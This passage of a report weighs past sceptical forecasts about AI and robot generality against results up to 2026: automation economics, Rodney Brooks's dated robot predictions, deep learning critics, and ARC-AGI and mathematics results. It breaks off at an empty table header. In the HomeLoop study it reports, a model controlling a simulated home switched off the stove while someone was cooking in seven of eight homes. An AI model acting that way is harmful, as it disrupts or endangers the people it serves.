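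Some of Susskind's other examples are weaker. He writes that a type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper, but the cars of 2005 raced across a desert and could not have coped with a city. He also cites restaurants that installed 100,000 tablets for ordering, but the tablets mostly passed part of the waiter's job to the customer.

He is also a little unfair to the original paper. Autor and colleagues warned in one footnote that it is a fallacy to think a computer must reproduce everything a person does, citing cash machines, which replaced tellers without making polite conversation. Another footnote cites Simon's point about surroundings. They knew about the exceptions in 2003 but did not expect them to matter much.

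Susskind proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that somebody can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not people do it that way. This test avoids the old mistake but is not much use for forecasting. Nobody could have looked at a left turn in 2004 and seen that it was routinisable, and Susskind himself says that the set of such tasks changes over time.

### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

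By 2013, driving had come to be seen as a job that computers could take over. In *The Future of Employment*, the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk of automation within about twenty years, and they gave truck driving a 79 per cent chance of being automated. They assumed that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task unless it involved one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to score 702 occupations by how much each required abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.

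Progress on *perception and manipulation* has been uneven. Machines now perceive a busy street well enough to drive through it, but they are still clumsy with unfamiliar objects and in cramped spaces. *Creative intelligence* is mostly no longer a bottleneck for work on a screen, since models write, illustrate and find original proofs. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle was stating what people value in creative work clearly enough to program it. This is another instance of Polanyi's paradox, and Burck had said much the same about Shakespeare in 1964.

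The prediction about *social intelligence* has held up better, but unevenly. Language models can write as persuasively as people, and many users confide in them. No machine can calm a frightened patient while helping them out of bed, though much of the difficulty is physical.

Ranking occupations by these bottlenecks therefore put some in the wrong order. Illustrators looked safer from automation than truck drivers, but anyone can now get a passable illustration from a machine, and nearly every truck still has a driver.

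### Why people still drive for a living

The economists' prediction about driving jobs held up much better than their claim about the technology. Twenty years after Levy and Murnane's book, people still did almost all paid driving. In 2026 the United States has a few thousand driverless taxis and about two million truckers, in addition to its bus, taxi and delivery drivers.

By the standard set out earlier, the economists were right about the outcome, but partly for reasons other than the inflexibility of machines. *RoboTruckers* points out that truckers also inspect their vehicles twice a day, secure loads, make repairs and deal with paperwork, and a machine that only drives does none of this. The federal rules for commercial vehicles run to about 600 pages, many of them written for human drivers. In a 2017 poll, 69 per cent of Americans thought that riding in a self-driving car sounded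 risky. But inflexibility was also part of the reason, because companies could not remove the driver until the cars could handle rare situations.

Taxis were carrying passengers without drivers in 2020, but driverless trucks began regular commercial runs between Dallas and Houston only in 2025. Many forecasters had expected trucks to be automated first, since freeways have no pedestrians and fewer surprises than city streets. But a taxi moving at 25 miles an hour can usually stop and wait for remote help when its software can't interpret the street, while stopping a loaded truck in freeway traffic is dangerous.

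## Have robots stayed as limited as the sceptics predicted?

Sceptical forecasts about robots have so far aged better than those about chess or translation. Many roboticists have come to agree with Herbert Simon that hands and legs are harder to replace than problem solving. Besides driving, for example, truckers load and repair their vehicles, which requires hands.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, abstract thought seems harder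 than it is because people are still bad at it.

If Moravec was right, machines should replace tax advisers before cleaners, because cleaning relies on abilities that evolved so long ago that people use them without noticing. Most people assume the opposite, that machines will take unskilled work first and professional work last.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, argues that nobody has tested the idea. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the other way round. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If those are left out, what is hard for people and what is hard for machines are bound to look like opposites. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks greatly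 improved object recognition in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind those networks were older than Moravec's book.

The paradox's claim about perception has failed, so it is not a law. But the order it suggests for automating paid work, which is much the same as Simon's, has held up so far.

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence gives the evolutionary explanation for that order but attributes it mainly to a shortage of data. Nobody posts instructions online for how to move your arm when scrubbing a greasy pan, because people all know how to do it but can't put it into words. This matters for forecasting because a company can't repeat a billion years of evolution, but it can pay people to collect data.

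### Lighthill's robots and Tesla's factory

Doubts about general-purpose robots had affected research funding long before Moravec's book. In the early 1970s, Britain's main funder of university science asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, to help it decide which artificial intelligence projects to support, as McCarthy recounts in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill's 1973 report was harshest about robots. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he found attempts to combine hand-eye coordination with common-sense problem solving entirely disappointing, and expected researchers to abandon that whole category of work within 25 years.

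Lighthill was wrong that people would stop trying to make general-purpose robots. Honda was building walking robots by the late 1980s, and Rodney Brooks started on a humanoid, a robot with roughly human shape, at MIT in 1992. Lighthill was right that general-purpose robots would be of little practical use by 1998.

Factories suit robots much better because engineers control the surroundings, but Tesla still automated too much. It planned a highly automated line for its Model 3 car and fell far behind its target of 5,000 cars a week. In April 2018 Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. The company removed a complex conveyor system and gave more work to people. It reached the target at the end of June, about six months late, with the help of an extra assembly line in a tent.

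One of Tesla's robots was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Musk told investors that it kept failing to pick up the fluffy mats, which a person can do without thinking. Engineers then tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and got rid of them. Anyone who had predicted that people would keep doing this job because robots can't handle floppy things would have been right about the robots' limits, but the job was eliminated.

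### Predictions with dates

Lighthill gave only a rough deadline and Moravec's paradox has no date, but Brooks was much more exact. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list, *My Dated Predictions*, and promised to score it every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He knows the robot business well, as one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

Most of Brooks's predictions give an earliest year for an event ("no earlier than"). Some give a latest year as well or instead, and a few use "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The table shows the main robot predictions, with his comments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and his mid-2026 review.

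| What the robot would do | Dates Brooks gave in 2018 | His view in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have dexterous hands that are generally available | No earlier than 2030, but by 2040 | Open; suction grippers are much better, but hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly |
| Get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet; in January he knew of no home robot that could manage clutter and even one step |
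| Help elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| Carry a package from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, with the 2028 date called 18 months early; no plausible demonstration so far |

These are far better forecasts than most in this field, because they name a task and a year. But a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. A forecast of "no earlier than 2030" for an expensive home robot would be correct whether the robot arrived in 2031 or 2090, so somebody who picked late dates for everything would get an excellent score.

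Brooks doesn't always take his predictions literally. In mid-2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one. Slow progress makes those two predictions safer if they are taken literally. He seems to treat the dates as estimates of when the robots will come, and on that reading he has been too optimistic about robots, as he often says.

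### Marking his own work

Judging two items early was reasonable. If nobody can demonstrate a robot that repeatedly helps a person out of bed, such a robot will not be in general use eighteen months later.

Brooks's treatment of taxis is harder to defend. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo has offered customers such a service in San Francisco since 2024, so on an ordinary reading the forecast was wrong by about eight years. Brooks still lists it as open, although he counts the same taxis as driverless when judging his forecast about fifty cities.

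He has a case. In 2018 companies were promising cars that would need no human help, but Waymo relies on remote staff and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Most human drivers treat a dark signal as a stop sign and carry on. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that stationary cars blocked the streets.

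However, he settled the rule only in January 2025, seven years after making the predictions, when he added a category of "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what companies had promised. He says openly that he wants to claim accuracy in such cases. An outside judge with written rules would probably have marked the 2032 forecast wrong.

The bias can also lower his own score. He had predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and in January 2026 he marked himself too optimistic, arguing that language models remember nothing beyond the current conversation. Popular chatbots had been keeping notes from earlier conversations since 2024, so he could have claimed at least a partial success. He gave the machines less credit than they deserved in the earlier case too, but there it protected his score.

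Brooks also has money at stake, and he is open about it. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would need them if humanoids are about to take over.

### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Brooks's most detailed argument is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, from September 2025. It mainly criticises Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure reported that a humanoid had learned to navigate from human video alone, but navigation does not require dexterity.

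Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, pictures and text. He argues that it worked because engineers already had good ways to capture the right information: telephones, cameras and writing, all developed so that people could hear, see or read things from far away. But there is no standard way to record, store and play back what a hand feels.

Hands also depend heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin. In a video from Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. Video of people's hands doesn't record what they feel. Brooks therefore predicts that even after 2036, the dexterity of robots in actual use will be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands.

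The match video is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman did light the match. She had also spent her life learning to use hands that could feel, whereas a robot that has never had touch might learn to rely on other clues. Brooks himself says language models succeeded without the direct experience of the world that he and other researchers had expected them to need.

In the same month, Brooks's colleague at Robust.AI, Benjie Holson, published fifteen household challenges for humanoids, including spreading peanut butter, using a key and turning a sock inside out. He chose tasks he thought would force robot makers to go beyond cameras and simple grippers, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had done eleven of them. It had no force sensors, but a camera near its fingers let it see how far the knife bent and the bread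 squashed, Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots, and cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

That is strong evidence against the idea that these tasks need a sense of touch, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could use the robot. Physical Intelligence reported an average success rate of 52 per cent after extra training on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Two of the hardest tasks were physically impossible for its gripper, which was too wide to go inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

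Figure has added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips and cameras to their palms, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. Its engineers apparently agree with Brooks that touch is worth having. But the new sensors weaken his forecast, which relied partly on companies continuing to collect the wrong data.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The best evidence about generality comes from robots working in places where they were not trained. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that put dishes in the sink and laundry in the basket in three real homes it had never seen. Varied training data mattered a great deal. When Physical Intelligence left out data from fixed robots in many other homes, the share of instructions the robot followed in unfamiliar conditions fell from 94 to 33 per cent.

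A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model from the same company. This single model made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as earlier models that the company had tuned for each job. It also followed instructions of three to six steps in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. Most surprisingly, it folded shirts with a pair of large, heavy arms for which the researchers had collected no laundry data. It did this about as well as ten expert human operators who were using those arms for that task for the first time, and it changed its grip to suit the arms.

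This is generality in the sense used throughout this report. No robot had much of it ten years ago, and it is still unreliable. In the largest trial in real homes, Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version without Figure's data on human behaviour. These results come from the company itself, but they suggest that learning from people helps more than Brooks allowed.

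A success rate of 56 per cent is a long way from a useful servant. If a household needs ten such jobs a day, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of a day without a failure is

0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about one day a year. To get through nine days in ten without a failure, the robot would have to succeed at about 99 per cent of jobs.

Simulated robots also do worse when their surroundings change. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate on tabletop tasks fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent when the conditions no longer resembled its training. *HomeLoop* (2026) had Gemma, a fairly small general-purpose model from Google, run a simulated robot and household devices. It completed 60 per cent of a set of tasks in the main house but 42 per cent in ten other homes. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tried it, the model switched off the stove while somebody was cooking.

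Larger general models do better, but their results vary widely from test to test. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) collects results up to October 2026. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best system on the test's leaderboard. On three broader tests, which cover many kinds of task or require the robot to explore, the best models succeeded only 17 to 23 per cent of the time.

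Sales of humanoid robots are growing faster than their usefulness. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public places, where a robot can justify its price by attracting attention. The robots that do most of the cleaning in homes are still vacuum cleaners, which are narrow systems.

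### The next ten years

The sceptics' argument has held longest for reliable physical work in places that haven't been prepared for robots, especially work that involves touching people. Simon's remark about hands and legs, now 66 years old, still describes most care work and repairs.

Robots' long record of failure is weak evidence about what they will be able to do in 2036. Computer vision also disappointed people for decades, then improved enormously within a few years. Robots failed for so long partly because nobody had a general model to start from or much data on physical skills. Companies now have general models and are paying for the data. Current failure rates, and how fast they fall, are a better guide than how long robots have been clumsy.

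The time between a demonstration and a product is a better reason for caution. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If home robots take as long after the demonstrations of 2025, they will go on sale in about 2040. They could come sooner, since a robot that drops a towel does less harm than a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, and people may buy a robot that only does the laundry.

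Care of the elderly may take longer because large walking robots are dangerous when they fall, a problem unrelated to generality. A robot that doubles in every dimension becomes eight times as heavy and needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot in case it falls. Small humanoids are safer, but too weak to hold anyone up. Wheels mostly prevent falls, but a robot on wheels can't climb stairs.

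## Was deep learning as narrow as its critics said?

The general models that now control some robots did not exist ten years ago. The best systems of 2016 used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and each trained network did one job. Critics described this narrowness accurately, but several also thought that deep learning itself caused it and that only a different method could fix it.

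### One network per game

In 2015 DeepMind reported that its program had learned to play 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, and that it did as well as people or better on 29 of them. The program was less general than this suggests. As Lake, Ullman and colleagues pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), DeepMind had trained the network afresh for every game, so a network that had mastered one game could not play another.

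Their main example was Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The network was trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play, about 460 times as much practice as the professional player had, and scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions came close to the professional's score, but one of them still scored less than half as much as the professional after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within about twenty minutes.

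Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that anyone who understands the game could adopt at once, but each would have required retraining the network. These goals included getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, and beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to a new game with years of experience and the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said the objection restated their point. People never start from scratch, so a machine meant to learn like a person needs prior knowledge too. They thought engineers might build this knowledge into future networks, or networks might learn it from related tasks. Networks have since acquired it in roughly the second way, so the paper has aged very well. It described a limit of the networks of 2016 and did not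 claim that the limit would last.

### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more pessimistic. His *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten limits of the method. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likened the list to Dreyfus's survey of the 1960s, but Marcus was more careful than Dreyfus. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they are claims about the methods of the time. The table marks where he added a forecast.

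| Limit of deep learning | Kind of claim | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs huge amounts of data | Methods of the day | Still true of training, but a trained model can pick up a new word or rule from one example |
| Transfers little to new situations | Methods of the day | Much less true on a screen; robots still do worse in new surroundings |
| Has no natural way to handle structure, such as clauses within clauses | Methods of the day, with a forecast of similar trouble in planning | Models handle long, nested sentences and plan large software projects |
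| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Methods of the day | Models do this routinely |
| Is hard to see inside | Methods of the day | Still largely true |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Methods of the day, with a forecast that common sense needs other tools | Models learn a great deal of prior knowledge from text |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Methods of the day | Models usually can when somebody describes the situation in words |
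| Presumes a stable world | Partly a forecast: this "may be problematic" | Partly true; a model's training ends on some date, though it can look up later events |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Methods of the day | Still true, though mistakes are rarer |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Methods of the day | Still hard to guarantee what a system will do |

The list was a mostly accurate description of deep learning in 2018. One of his examples was a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

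Marcus thought most of the limits had a common cause, which he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to repeat numbers written in binary, but used only even numbers for training. When he gave them 15, they answered 14. Every training number had ended in 0, so the networks had never learned to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that networks can fill in the gaps between their examples but cannot go beyond them, and that deep learning had no general solution to this.

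Gary Marcus's explicit forecasts did worse than his descriptions. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that machines would not match human flexibility until researchers added completely different kinds of tools to it. He listed questions that people find trivial, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and said that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to answer them with deep learning. Deep learning did not hit a wall, and chatbots now answer such questions easily. The improvement came from much larger neural networks trained on much more varied data.

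### How one model came to do many tasks

Researchers got from one network per game to one model for most office work in four steps.

They began by training on varied text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts the network's connections to reduce its loss:

loss = −ln P(next word | the words before it)

When a model predicts the next word, its loss is 0.69 if it gave the correct word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it only 0.01. The training text includes recipes, court judgments, chess commentaries and computer code, and it is hard to predict the next word of a court judgment without picking up some law. Predicting words is a single task, but doing it well over the whole internet involves parts of thousands of others. Training on this much text also got round the problem with the even numbers. Researchers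 did this mainly by supplying so many examples that few questions fall far outside them, rather than by teaching networks to go far beyond their examples.

The next step was learning from examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed this clearly in 2020. If someone typed a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model would usually supply the French. Nothing in the network changed, and nobody had trained it specially to translate.

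Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning had no way to learn an idea from a definition in words. He made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21, which a person understands immediately. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them correctly in sentences.

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it only continued text, so it might answer a question with more questions. OpenAI fixed this by training the model further on examples of people carrying out written requests and on ratings of which answers people preferred. In 2022, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. Users could now just ask for what they wanted, without setting up the task with examples.

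The last step was reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. In 2024 OpenAI's first model of this kind, o1, solved about 74 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, up from 12 per cent for the company's previous model.

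### Questions the models were supposed to fail

GPT-3 still made absurd mistakes, and in August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published some of them in MIT Technology Review. One prompt described a very thirsty person who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and can't smell it because of a cold. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In another test, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

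These were fair tests, and the results were accurate for 2020. But Marcus and Davis thought that such systems learn how people use words and don't learn about the world, which implied that more of the same training would not help much. It did help, and a current model has you drink the juice and suggests tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a riskier prediction in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, because it is too obvious to write down. He therefore predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and people were soon posting its correct answers to the question. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written down that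 exact fact, but people have written a great deal about trays, trolleys, tablecloths and removal vans, and the models evidently inferred it from that.

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet with fairly clear terms. He predicted that by 2029 AI would be able to do no more than two of five things: explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. As of 2026, models can do the first two fairly well and the last very well, but no robot can do the third. The bet is still open, partly because "reliably" and "bug-free" leave room for argument, but Marcus looks more likely to lose than win.

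### Chollet's test of learning

All of these critics tested models with particular questions, which a model can answer correctly because it was trained on similar ones. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a test that would rule this out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence, because its makers can produce as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same prior knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

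Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a different rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few example pairs of grids. The test-taker then sees the first grid of a new pair and has to draw the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains the beginning of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second, the line continues until it reaches the obstacle and then bounces off at an angle. A person needs only basic ideas about objects, counting, shapes and movement to solve the puzzles.

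Early results were what Chollet had hoped for. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that the best score was still about 34 per cent in early 2024, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Chollet was therefore right that making models bigger would not be enough. Scores rose quickly later that year, first when competitors trained their models further during the test on each puzzle's own examples, and then when models began to reason at length before answering.

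| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | About $4,500 a puzzle |
| 1 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 a puzzle |
| 2 | April 2025 | o3, on a cheaper setting | 3% | |
| 2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
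| 2 | Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 a puzzle |
| 2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% | |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% | |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | $26,000 or $19,000 for the whole test |
| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% or 100% | |

The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Where the table gives two scores, the lower one comes from the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

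People do less well than the phrase "easy for humans" suggests. The average person scores 60 per cent on the second version, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and takes about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, states that humans can solve all of it, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

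The third version replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. In other words, it tests much of what Lake and colleagues had found missing in 2016. The score for each level compares *h*, the number of moves a good human player needed, with *a*, the number the machine needed:

score = (h / a)²

A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25 per cent on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Official runs stop at about five times the human number of moves, so any finished level earns at least roughly 4 per cent. The models of March 2026 scored below 1 per cent, which means they finished hardly any levels.

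By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score counts moves and doesn't include cost. Even the cheaper run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set, most of which a person can finish in a few minutes.

ARC Prize also reports that the model wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning. This partly supports Marcus, who argued in 2018 that networks should be combined with programs that manipulate symbols. He was right that symbols help, but he expected engineers to build the symbolic part, and here the network came up with it.

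### A remaining gap or a moving line?

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, says its purpose is to measure the gap between machines and people. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", which sounds like an admission that the foundation will release a harder test whenever machines pass the current one. The foundation is already planning a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

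Chollet had a good answer to this complaint in 2019. Skill at chess is a fair sign of intelligence in a person, who must have used general intelligence to learn the game, but in a program it may show only that the programmers were intelligent. His definition of intelligence has not changed since then, and the new versions of his test are attempts to measure the same thing after machines found ways to do well on the old ones without it.

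However, the designers choose the kind of task after seeing what machines fail at, so we learn little from a low score at launch. We learn more from how long scores stay low. Machines needed about five years to do well on the first version, about one year on the second and less than six months on the third. When the third came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine that can learn whatever a person can. Machines have since improved rapidly on it, so by his standard they have made real progress towards AGI.

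Arguments that relied on the low scores were soon out of date. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* cited the "persistent difficulty" of these puzzles for neural networks as support for a theory that such networks do not naturally reason by combining parts. By then, neural networks had scored above 80 per cent on the second version of the puzzles.

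*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a better objection, that the test may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network that scored 44 per cent on the first version's public puzzles after an hour and a half of training on nothing else. The network can't do anything except these puzzles, so some of the puzzles in a test of generality can be solved without generality. It scored only 7 per cent on the second version, which suggests that the newer puzzles are harder to solve this way.

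Training data are a problem too. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model referred to the puzzle's numbers by their usual ARC colours, although nobody had told it about the colours or named the test. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. The foundation suspects that companies' models have trained, perhaps by accident, on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to learn anything new. That would make the high scores on the first two versions less impressive. The objection is weaker for the third version, because its hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones.

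Scores also depend on how the model is set up. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored nothing by itself and 97.1 per cent with software researchers had designed around a few of the public games. In another game it scored nothing either way. Most people would call that software narrow, but letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves is useful in more than one game, and a person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved when it could remember its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the gap the foundation measured in the spring was therefore due to limits the test had placed on the model's memory.

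The competition entries are in between. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built from a freely available language model that ran without internet access. For the games, it tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of what it had confirmed and ruled out. On the public leaderboards, it scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The language model is general, but Frieder put a lot of work into preparing it for these two tests.

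### How broad are the models of 2026?

Puzzles and games are a small part of what people do, and tests of knowledge show more of the models' breadth. Humanity's Last Exam is a fixed set of expert questions for comparing systems, on subjects from classics to chemistry. The best model scored 8 per cent on it in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had a slight advantage because it could use tools, and the first score was low by design because the organizers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. Still, few people, if any, could answer most of these questions outside their own field.

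The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to explain away, since nobody could have trained a model on proofs that did not exist.

| Result | Date | What produced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane | May | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, about networks of points and lines | By July | GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model |
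| Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | By July | Claude Fable, a general-purpose model |
| Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force | September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents working for 88 hours |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers | November | A start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model |
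| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed | November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude |

The set-ups that produced the Navier–Stokes and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs used many agents or a system designed for research, but only this organization around the model was specialized. AlphaGo played only Go, whereas the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis belongs to a family that people also use to write emails.

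In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines that produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as still well out of reach. Scoring that claim requires deciding what counts as a paradigm shift. A few years ago, most mathematicians would have considered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis a strong candidate, but the ARC Prize Foundation can reply that people had already stated the problem precisely.

The paper's more specific argument about training data is that today's models reason well only where they already know a lot about the subject and where something can check their answers exactly during training. It argues that people's reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject in this way. Mathematics has an enormous literature and proofs that a computer can check, so on this theory models should do best there. People may also have supplied some of the ideas behind OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes.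 The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The critics' other reply is that the models are unreliable, and Marcus's ninth limit, which concerns reliability, has held up better than most of his list. A system that finds a proof in one attempt out of a thousand is extremely valuable because a computer can check the proofs and discard the other 999, but an accountant who gets one tax return in a thousand right is useless. Models do far better than that at ordinary work, but an employer cannot learn from the mathematical results how often they will be wrong.

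## Which limits on generality do sceptics point to now?

Most sceptics in 2026 accept that a single model can draft a contract, write software and prove a theorem, but they think it lacks something people need in order to do a whole job.

Four sceptical arguments get the most attention. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that models do much better where success is easy to check than on open-ended work. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that models don't keep learning after deployment. Yann LeCun thinks language models don't properly understand the physical world. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), uses company data to argue that agents are far less reliable in real work than on tests.

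| Argument | Limit premise | Need premise | Timing premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
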